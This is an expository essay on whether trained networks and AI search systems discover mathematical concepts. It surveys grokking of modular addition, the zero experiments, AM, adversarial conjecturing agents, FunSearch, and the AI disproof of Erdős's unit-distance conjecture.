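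A more serious difficulty is that a base model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in principle it "contains" every solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It finds the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model succeeds about 35% of the time. The base model could already produce each step occasionally, but for practical purposes the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

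Two other groups reported gains of this kind in 2025. In *ProRL*, researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. The trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematical tests where the original was already good, the trained model did worse than the original when both had many attempts. The original had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so it was not an ordinary base model.

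In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues trained a model on families of programming problems that it could not solve even in many attempts. A reward only for complete solutions would have been zero every time, so they first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later rewarded only programs that passed every test. After a long period with almost no complete solutions, the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model could also combine the skills it had learned, but it did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

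These findings don't contradict those of Yue and colleagues, who studied models trained by the usual methods of the time. According to its title, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic about training with a curriculum, in which problems typically become harder as the model improves. Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem about chains of links suggests why this could work. They found that a model can learn to solve longer problems than it has seen, but only if its training includes enough short ones. Sun and colleagues could give partial credit because they had tests that a half-finished program could pass, but someone would have to invent such tests for a half-formed mathematical concept.

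## What mathematics do networks find in training alone?

A model that writes out its reasoning can try several approaches before it answers, so its successes don't show what it learned from training alone. Small networks that answer in a single pass give clearer evidence, because researchers can analyze how they compute their answers. Much of this work has used modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, (9 + 5) mod 12 is 2.

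### Numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add mod 113. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own input, so nothing in the input format showed that 5 comes after 4 or that counting returns to 0 after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers first reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and call it "grokking".

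By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It turns each number a into an angle, wa, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency. Counting up by 113 takes the angle through k full turns, back to where it started.
2. It combines the two angles with rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
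3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for several frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. At the right answer this happens for every frequency at once. Here are the scores for 5 + 4 mod 7, where the answer is 2:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
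|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but with a larger modulus the margin becomes tiny. Mod 113, a network that used only k = 1 would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The main network in the study used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

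Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. When they removed almost everything except those five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so what they removed was mostly noise.

Gradient descent had a downhill path to this method, but as in parity learning, the usual measures didn't show the progress. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes, which left almost no errors to learn from. The trigonometric method then developed over the next 8,000 passes, while the loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and new ones. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, as the network lost what it had memorised.

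Much of the push toward the trigonometric method came from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. This method solves the problem with smaller weights than a memorised table does, so weight decay favours it. The networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure toward simplicity. Engineers chose to add that pressure, but it contains no information about circles or angles. The delay before the networks generalise also depends on the amount of data, and it disappears with enough training pairs.

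### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers soon disagreed about whether all such networks use the same method. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported two kinds, which they named the clock and the pizza. A clock network adds the two angles, as described above. A pizza network finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. The direction of this midpoint gives the average of the two angles, and so their sum. But when the numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. A pizza network's answers are therefore less certain for such pairs, at least at that frequency.

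In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that both are versions of a single, more general method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. A network does something similar but less exact. Each unit responds to a set of answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share.

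On this account, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones, for both prime and composite moduli. The exception was the simplest design, which has one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings (learned lists of numbers that stand for each input). In those networks, the number of frequencies is about half the modulus, or 56 when the modulus is 113.

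In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers trained hundreds of networks to add mod 59 and also examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer, the supposed clock networks had the same disc-shaped arrangement as the pizza networks. The researchers concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. A network that receives the two numbers side by side, without blending them first, arranges them on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. To tell these shapes apart, the researchers used homology, which was part of their analysis software and not something they found in the networks. It distinguishes the shapes by their loops, since a disc has none, a circle has one and a torus has two.

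The dispute continues. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) warns that a good fit proves little, because the clock formulas explain 81% of the variation in an artificial pizza network's outputs, and the pizza formulas explain just as much for an artificial clock. Adding the pizza formulas to the clock formulas explained another 19 percentage points for an artificial pizza network, but never more than 0.12 points for networks trained to add mod 31, so the trained networks' outputs look like those of a clock. This doesn't necessarily contradict Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who looked mainly at earlier layers and also found nearly circular outputs in networks that receive the numbers side by side.

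The rival accounts agree that training arranges the numbers in circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also finds periodic features when the network has to read the numbers from images and draw the answer. Repetition may matter more than exact sines and cosines, since *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves, which jump between two values, also solve the task if they are wide enough.

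### Beyond addition

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of things with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of them into a third. The ways of shuffling five cards form another group, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. The order of the shuffles matters, unlike the order of the numbers in addition.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks use the same method for all groups. In this method, the network represents each element as a matrix, a grid of numbers that can describe a rotation or reflection, and multiplies the matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the method reduces to adding angles.

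Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They found that the network divides the shuffles into blocks called cosets, whose members have something in common. For instance, every shuffle is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and an even shuffle followed by an odd one is odd. Every network they trained had at least two units that tracked whether shuffles were even or odd. Other units helped determine whether the combined shuffle puts a particular item in a particular place. With five items there are 25 pairings of item and place, and knowing which of them occur identifies the shuffle.

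Stander and colleagues needed extensive work to understand why two teams had interpreted the same networks so differently, and they warn that it is hard to be confident even in such a simple setting. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) offered another account and tested it with mathematical proofs about the networks they had trained.

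*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every finite group, gradient descent from a random start drives each unit to a single irreducible representation. Irreducible representations are the basic ways of writing a group as matrices, from which all the other ways can be built. For modular addition, they correspond to the frequencies. The proof uses an idealised form of gradient descent and units that square their input. Stander and colleagues used a different kind of unit, so the proof doesn't settle the disagreement about shuffles. It also assumes that the network trains on every pair, so it can't explain success on pairs the network hasn't seen. *Learning words in groups* (2025) reports that networks do generalise, again after a delay, even when trained on longer formulas that combine two elements and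 their inverses several times.

### Have these networks discovered anything?

One reason to call this a discovery is that the inputs were arbitrary labels, and nobody told the network that the numbers form a cycle. It had to infer that from a partly filled table, and what it learned worked for thousands of pairs outside its training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the network with finding a principle, a smarter way to add than laying numbers end to end. The structure is also mathematically important. Irreducible representations belong to a theory that mathematicians began developing only in the 1890s, and the theorem by He and colleagues shows that gradient descent can find them without being given a description.

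However, a network trained to add mod 113 cannot state the principle or use it elsewhere. It has no input for a 114th number, and its angles are wrong for any other modulus. A person who understood the clock picture could add mod 114 immediately. The explanations also came entirely from people, who used tools mathematicians already had, such as Fourier analysis (breaking patterns down into waves). Researchers spent years arguing over whether the network had learned a clock, a pizza or a set of remainders, which they would not have done if the weights contained an explicit concept.

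In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for three basic ideas of group theory in trained networks and got mixed results.

Networks trained on addition showed signs of commutativity, the rule that a + b = b + a. During training, they began to give matching answers to a + b and b + a earlier than they did for other pairs of problems with the same sum. But networks trained on data that left out one number rarely gave matching answers when a or b was that number, though they did so more often than chance.

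The researchers also looked for subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the whole group, such as the even numbers mod 100. In many networks, a probe could detect from the internal activity whether both inputs belonged to a subgroup, and it was less accurate on random sets of the same size. In other networks that had learned the task equally well, the probe did little better than guessing.

Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that the networks had learned the identity element, which in modular addition is zero. Adding zero changes nothing, so someone who notices this can fill in a whole row and column of the table. The networks improved on those entries no faster than on the others. They also couldn't reliably add zero to a number that had been missing from training. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that a special rule for zero would help a network very little. With 100 numbers, it would apply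 to only 199 of the 10,000 pairs.

The test with missing numbers is harder for these networks than for a person. A person who has never calculated with 37 can still answer 37 + 0, because the same symbol appears in the question and the answer. In these networks, the input for 37 and the output for 37 are separate, and only training can connect them. If 37 never appears as an input, gradient descent has no information about how to adjust the weights that lead from it. The failure shows that the networks lack a general rule about zero, but their design also made such a rule nearly impossible to apply.

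These networks have therefore discovered something in the sense of forming an internal representation, but a representation that only researchers can name is not yet an explicit concept. Someone who catches a ball must have some internal grasp of its path, but that doesn't mean they have discovered the parabola. A scientist who studied the catcher and worked out the curve would have introduced the concept. Similarly, a network trained on a new area of mathematics could form a representation that researchers then turn into a concept. The main difficulty, as Kvinge and colleagues point out, is that extracting an idea nobody has yet is much harder than finding the ideas they already knew to look for.

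### Can a language model discover zero?

Zero is a good test of the stronger sense of discovery because it's a simple concept that people did without for a long time. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), Zeng, Griffiths and Lake trained language models on arithmetic without zero, then tested them on problems that needed it.

Each problem involved adding or subtracting two to four single digits, as in 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of the 10,000 training problems had zero as one of the numbers or as the whole answer, but all 1,000 test problems did, for example 3 − 3 = 0 or 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. The symbol 0 appeared in training only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20, and made up 2.5% of the symbols that the models learned to produce.

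The main models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether language helps models, as some psychologists think it helps children understand numbers, so they compared a model that had first learned English with one that started from random weights. Ordinary English text would have exposed the model to the mathematics it was meant to find, so they removed documents containing mathematical symbols and turned most numerals into words. This left 45% of the documents. They confirmed that the resulting model assigned much lower probability to arithmetic than a model trained on ordinary text did. They also tested the model trained on ordinary text and a much smaller model with no language training.

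None of the models learned to use zero. Over 50,000 training steps, they became good at new problems without zero, but their accuracy on problems with zero showed no sign of improving. This was true even of the model that had been trained on ordinary text, which includes numerals and sums.

Zeng and colleagues analysed the mistakes from one training run. When the right answer was 0, the model often wrote one of the nearest numbers instead, giving −1 in 59% of its errors and 1 in another 12%. When 0 was one of the numbers to add or subtract, 91% of the wrong answers would have been right if 0 had meant 3, 4 or 5, so in these errors the model mostly treated the unfamiliar symbol as a middling digit.

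The models may have had more of the concept of zero than their answers show. The rules for the training data allowed problems such as 3 − 3 + 5 = 5, in which the running total passes through zero. A model that solves these from left to right needs some internal state for "nothing so far". It would still lack the connection between that state and the symbol 0. Zeng and colleagues didn't look inside the models for such a state, so this is only a possibility.

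No training problem had 0 standing alone, so how a model would have handled one did not affect the loss. Training therefore did not push the models to make the connection. A learner could still have made it by reasoning that the 0 in 10 marks an empty place and that 3 − 3 leaves nothing. But the models had to answer immediately, without intermediate steps, so the experiment tests what the outer search left in the weights and leaves almost no room for an inner search.

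### Is zero special?

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment, leaving out each of the other digits in turn. The models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst when it was 0, 9 or 1. In base 8, where the digits run from 0 to 7, the hardest were 0, 7 and 1.

Zero is therefore difficult partly because it lies at the end of the range. A model can guess what 5 means from its neighbours on both sides, whereas 0 and 9 have neighbours on only one. The models' internal representations fit this explanation, since a missing 4 or 5 ended up similar to more of the other digits than a missing 0 or 9 did. Someone who already uses 8 needs no conceptual breakthrough to use 9, so the experiment is partly about extrapolation and only partly about the idea that nothing can be a number.

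### Learning zero from examples

The models did much better once some training problems included zero. With 64 such problems among the 10,000, the model that had learned English first answered more than 60% of the test problems correctly. With 1,024, it answered more than 90% correctly.

The model without language training also improved, but it needed more examples. Learning English first reduced the number of examples needed to reach the same accuracy by 48.5% (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%), averaged over the different amounts of data.

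It isn't clear why the language training helped. The model might have connected 0 with words such as "nothing". It had probably also read the word "zero", because the filter converted numerals into words instead of removing them. Or training on text may have taught it general ways to process sequences of symbols, which would help with any new digit. Zeng and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by also measuring how much language training helped with a missing 5, but they made this comparison only for zero.

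Learning from 64 worked examples is closer to being taught than to discovering something, because someone who already had the concept wrote the examples. The result does show that gradient descent can learn to use zero from a modest amount of data, so the obstacle was the lack of a training signal.

### What about larger models and people?

Today's large models were all trained on text about zero, so asking them about it can't show whether they would discover it on their own. Zeng and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with two open models of about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B. They replaced every digit and arithmetic sign with a symbol absent from the models' earlier training data, then trained the models on the problems without zero. These models did no better than the smaller ones.

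This result gives little evidence about whether the larger models have the concept of zero, since it appeared many times in their original training data. They failed to recognise familiar arithmetic behind new symbols, at least well enough to supply the missing symbol. They too had to answer without intermediate steps. Zeng and colleagues leave both still larger models and step-by-step reasoning for future work, and either could change the result. A cleaner test would use a large model trained only on texts written before people had zero, but far too few such texts survive.

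People themselves were slow to treat zero as a number. The Babylonians wrote numbers in base 60, so 61 was a one followed by a one, and 3,601 was a one, an empty place and another one. They eventually introduced a sign for the empty place, but they didn't treat it as a number. In 628 the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with zero. Zeng and colleagues count more than 2,400 years between the beginnings of the Babylonian system and those rules. Historians usually date the Babylonian sign to the last few centuries BC, which is still most of a millennium before Brahmagupta's rules.

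Almost everyone who has ever used zero was taught it. The Romans ran an empire without it, and Europeans later learned to calculate with it from Arabic mathematicians, who had learned it from India. The Maya developed a zero independently.

The models started from roughly the Babylonian position, with a 0 that marked an empty place in 10 and 20. If most people in that position also failed to treat zero as a number, the models' failure distinguishes them only from a few exceptional inventors, who had years to think and problems of their own to solve. The test was also stricter than history in one respect, because a person who invented zero could write it in any way, while a model had to guess that the experimenters wanted the symbol from the end of 10. Zeng and colleagues tested only models, and it would be hard to find adults who have never heard of zero for comparison.

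## Have models combined with search produced new mathematical concepts?

The models that failed to discover zero had to answer immediately, so they had almost no opportunity to search. Other systems combine a trained model with a long search, as AlphaZero does in chess, and in 2026 some of them settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. They didn't necessarily introduce new concepts, because a system can prove a statement or construct an object using only existing ideas.

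### Proofs, constructions and concepts

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. Number 728 is, roughly, about when one product of factorials divides another. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, resolved it together in early 2026. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This was a real success at proving, but the problem used only familiar terms, and an answer would count as a solution with or without a new idea.

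Another Erdős problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model constructed arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős had thought possible. The arrangements were new objects, but the model built them with existing number theory.

Groups are an example of a new concept. For centuries mathematicians looked for a formula that would solve equations of the fifth degree, as the quadratic formula does for the second. To explain why there isn't one, they had to study how an equation's solutions can be shuffled, which led them to define groups. Others then used groups on different problems, such as classifying crystals. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, suggest that defining groups may have mattered more than the theorem that no such formula exists.

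### A program that invented numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the first well-known program meant to invent mathematical concepts, at Stanford in 1976. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as lists and equality, and a few hundred rules of thumb for changing concepts and judging which were interesting. AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, though it proved nothing about them.

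Critics asked how much of this Lenat had built in. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. To test whether two lists are equal, a Lisp program can compare their first items and then apply the same test to the rest. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is close to counting. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded that AM had worked largely because small changes to Lisp programs often produce meaningful mathematics. AM found much less of interest once it moved away from the ideas that Lisp expresses briefly.

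AM searched locally, and numbers were close to its starting concepts in the representation it used. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Quo Vadis?* that people also wrote all the rules for other discovery programs of that period.

### Can a program rediscover homology?

In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 because it has a hole. The correct value for a solid with g holes is 2 − 2g. Mathematicians call V − E + F the Euler characteristic.

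Homology gives another way to calculate this number. First, divide the surface into triangles. Then make a table, ∂₁, with a row for each vertex and a column for each edge, to record which vertices each edge joins. A second table, ∂₂, has a row for each edge and a column for each triangle. In linear algebra, the rank of a table is the number of columns that are independent of one another, and its nullity is the number of columns minus the rank. The Betti numbers are

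- b₀ = V − rank ∂₁, which counts the separate pieces;
- b₁ = nullity ∂₁ − rank ∂₂, which is twice the number of holes for a sphere or a torus;
- b₂ = nullity ∂₂, which is 1 for a sphere or a torus.

The Euler characteristic is also b₀ − b₁ + b₂. Here are both calculations for a tetrahedron and for the torus with the fewest possible triangles:

| | Tetrahedron | Torus |
|---|---|---|
| V, E, F | 4, 6, 4 | 7, 21, 14 |
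| V − E + F | 2 | 0 |
| Rank and nullity of ∂₁ | 3 and 3 | 6 and 15 |
| Rank and nullity of ∂₂ | 3 and 1 | 13 and 1 |
| b₀, b₁, b₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| b₀ − b₁ + b₂ | 2 | 0 |

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether a computer could find and relate these two definitions from data on surfaces, using only linear algebra. Their system has two agents with opposing goals.

The conjecturing agent tries to produce a statement that a prover can prove. It controls a symbolic regression program, which fits formulas to data, instead of writing formulas itself. The agent chooses which symbols to favour and how many partial formulas to look for. The program finds these formulas, then joins them with logical terms such as "and" and "implies". The agent receives its largest reward when the prover succeeds and the statement passes checks for triviality. It also gets a small reward for longer statements.

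The skeptical agent loses as much as the conjecturing agent gains from a proof. It controls how much weight the regression program gives to each surface. If λᵢ is the weight of surface i, and s(i) is 1 when statement s is true of that surface and 0 otherwise, then the accuracy of s is

Σ λᵢ s(i) / Σ λᵢ

The formula V − E + F = 2 is true of spheres but false of tori. On data with equal numbers of each, weighted equally, its accuracy is 50%. If each torus has only a tenth of the weight of a sphere, its accuracy rises to 91%. Euler was in a similar position because he had looked only at polyhedra without holes. Changing the weights changes how well a formula scores, so one that describes only part of the data can become worth keeping.

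A gradient method trains the neural networks that make the agents' choices. The regression program searches for formulas by mutation and selection, so the system combines gradient descent with evolutionary search.

### What the system found

Aggarwal and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows their results for spheres and tori, with b₀ = 1 and b₂ = 1 given as premises.

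| Version | Statements with V − E + F | Statements with b₁ | Proven statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.47% | 5.67% | 12.72% |
| Random noise added to the provability score | 1.15% | 1.99% | 7.84% |
| No reward for provability | 2.44% | 3.24% | 7.02% |
| No skeptical agent | 2.39% | 4.63% | 5.90% |
| Regression with random settings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the full system related the two definitions in this setting. It also had the highest share of proven statements that used either concept. Its 95% confidence interval (9.8% to 16.8%) doesn't overlap with the intervals for the version without a provability reward or the version without the skeptical agent. But for V − E + F alone, removing either part made almost no difference. The intervals come from resampling fifteen evaluation runs, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers trained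 the system again.

The system found Betti numbers much more often when the data included Klein bottles, which are closed surfaces with only one side. Aggarwal and colleagues think this is because including them made b₂ vary while b₀ stayed the same.

In a harder test, the surfaces could have several separate pieces, and the only premise was the rank-nullity theorem (rank plus nullity equals the number of columns). The system proved that if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁. This relates the two definitions, but the two equations are equivalent under the rank-nullity theorem. When the surfaces were only spheres and tori, the system proved that if b₁ = 0, then V − E + F is not 0, which is weaker than Euler's claim that the value is 2. None of the four statements that the researchers count as successes is the full equation V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

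### Did the system already know the answer?

This system used a language model only as one possible prover, and a proof script written in advance gave the same qualitative results. If a language model had proposed the statements, its success would mean little, because textbooks contain the whole theory.

The researchers' own knowledge entered through the variables. They gave the regression program the rank, nullity, height and width of each table. With these eight variables there are only 28 ways to set one equal to another, and one of them, nullity ∂₁ = rank ∂₂, says that b₁ = 0. The equality of the two definitions also takes only a line to prove:

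b₀ − b₁ + b₂ = V − (rank ∂₁ + nullity ∂₁) + (rank ∂₂ + nullity ∂₂) = V − E + F

Describing surfaces with such tables was itself a major step, and Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to control for this. Their challenge resembles one from the mathematician Michael Harris, who asked whether an AI given only Euclid's axioms would rediscover the Euler characteristic. They say their harder test essentially meets his challenge, but the AI in Harris's version would have to produce much more on its own.

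The supplied variables didn't make the problem trivial, since regression with random settings produced 723 different partial formulas, none of which used b₁ or V − E + F. The rewards therefore steered the search toward useful combinations. But people, not the system, recognised those combinations as Betti numbers. The system's vocabulary was fixed, so it couldn't name b₁ and use it as a new variable. It came closer than AM to explaining why a concept is useful, but it didn't explicitly introduce one.

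### Searching for better programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) looked for objects that a computer can score, such as large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three in a line, chosen from a grid that has three positions in each direction and wraps around at the edges. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows the size of the largest cap set.

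FunSearch looked for a program that builds a good set. People wrote most of the program and left one function for a language model to improve. This function gave each point a priority, and the rest of the program added points in that order, leaving out any that would complete a line. The search then repeated four steps:

1. Choose some of the best functions found so far and show them to the language model.
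2. Have the model write a new version.
3. Run the new version and let a verifier check and score the result.
4. Keep the versions that score well.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Gradient descent had trained its language model beforehand on text and code, but the weights stayed fixed during the search, so all further progress came from proposing and selecting programs. By contrast, DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor, which looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, used reinforcement learning to train its network on the problem itself.

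Writing programs also lets a search reach very different objects through small edits. Changing one line of the priority function can move hundreds of points at once, which would take hundreds of steps in a search that moves points individually.

AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method from single functions to whole programs. One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that used gradient descent for its numerical work. Gradient descent had also trained the model that proposed the changes, while an evolutionary search chose which programs to keep.

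*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) classifies both systems as searches through a predetermined space. People had defined cap sets and decided that larger ones were better. But people can get ideas from a program in a way they can't from a list of points. The FunSearch researchers noticed a symmetry in one of the system's programs for a related problem and turned it into something they could state and reuse. They then used it to narrow a further search that improved the known bound.

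### How a model disproved Erdős's conjecture

The unit-distance problem fits this description less well, because nobody had told the model which kind of arrangement to try. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) notes that the model was designed for general-purpose reasoning rather than for mathematics.

Erdős's own arrangement was a square grid. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, a point well inside the grid has four others at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those twelve at distance 1. In larger grids, some distances occur in even more ways, so with the right scaling the number of unit distances grows slightly faster than the number of points.

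Erdős conjectured that the number of unit distances among n points can't grow much faster than n. For any fixed ε > 0, sufficiently large sets of n points should have fewer than n^(1+ε) unit distances. The model proved that this is false for some ε. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. Their version gives an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value refutes the conjecture.

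We can treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. Erdős stayed within this number system and let the grid grow. The model instead kept the range of sizes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, each containing many numbers of size exactly 1. Adding such a number to a point moves the point one unit, so these numbers produce unit distances throughout the set. Theorems from the 1960s guarantee that infinitely many suitable number systems exist.

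Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people might have missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and let the set of points grow inside it, but every choice of system gives the same bound as the original grid. Someone who tried one system after another would see no improvement, a plateau in the terms used earlier, and so would have no reason to let the systems themselves grow without limit. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly tried to build a counterexample and had thought of increasing the complexity of the number systems, but the approach seemed daunting.

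The model crossed the plateau in its chain of thought. Arul Shankar writes that it went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. Gradient descent had trained the model before it saw this problem, but the model found the construction by searching in its chain of thought.

### New ideas or new uses of old ones?

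The nine mathematicians agree that the result is impressive but differ about its originality. Shankar thinks it shows AI models can have original, ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group with the right expertise could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if anyone had thought to bring such a group together. She also notes that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier ideas.

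Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was a little less surprised when he learned that the result was a construction that disproved the conjecture. A proof would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, and the disproof introduced none. Mathematicians did learn from it that number theory has more to contribute to such problems than they had suspected.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a way to make this judgement more precise. Suppose we give an expert a sequence of hints, written in a code that makes common hints short. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit. If k bits of hints are enough to reconstruct a proof in time t, its difficulty is roughly

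2ᵏ + t

The first term is there because the expert could try every possible sequence of k bits without help, just as someone could try every combination of the lock with 20 switches. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length suggests. He had never considered looking for a counterexample to this conjecture.

Gowers guesses that the unit-distance construction needs a fairly short sequence because many of its ideas were already in the literature. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need a much longer one, because they brought several unexpected ideas into geometry. But he stresses that this is speculation, and he doesn't expect progress in AI mathematics to stall soon. His measure concerns how hard a proof is to find, which isn't the same as its value to others, since a useful definition might be easy to describe and a very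 difficult proof might contain nothing reusable.

A formal version of the proof shows that it depends on existing theory. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that translated the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation assumes two earlier results without proving them, both from the theory that supplies the number systems.

### Open problems since the summer of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that another model, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. One result was that non-sofic groups exist. Mathematicians had introduced sofic groups around 2000 but didn't know whether every group was sofic. The model answered an important question, but about a concept that people had invented. A post by thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves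 Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a claim that two other models have since proved the same result in ordinary chat sessions.

OpenAI published Lean proofs of the results. The proofs remove the need to trust the model's reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether it matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results use recent ideas from other people's work without properly citing them. OpenAI also didn't say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve (Willison, 2026).

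A fixed set of problems shows the success rate more clearly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the 652 problems then open on Bloom's website, chosen for their interest and difficulty. Each AI system had to prove or disprove them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved two problems (3%). According to Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark, each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

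By late October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. Epoch AI's count includes all solutions, even those found by people or by AI systems with larger budgets, so it is not one model's score. Neither figure measures new concepts. A Lean proof may contain new definitions, but the benchmark gives credit only for settling the given statement.

In October OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of new concepts, because a thousand correct theorems could all use existing definitions, and a single new definition can change a field. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a separate collection of open problems and uses mathematicians' opinions to rank how significant a solution would be.

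### What would count as discovering a concept?

Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a system that makes mathematical discoveries by itself. Most concern theorems, but one requires the system to propose new definitions. Others require it to pick out a few of its proposals as especially interesting, explain why, and keep making discoveries as it adds earlier ones to its knowledge. The system can start with little mathematics and rediscover what people already know. A concept passes their final test if it helps to solve an open problem, or if it opens up new directions and people or systems keep using it.

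Some systems already judge a definition by how much it shortens what they know. The usefulness of a definition A for a collection of mathematics P is

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten with A)

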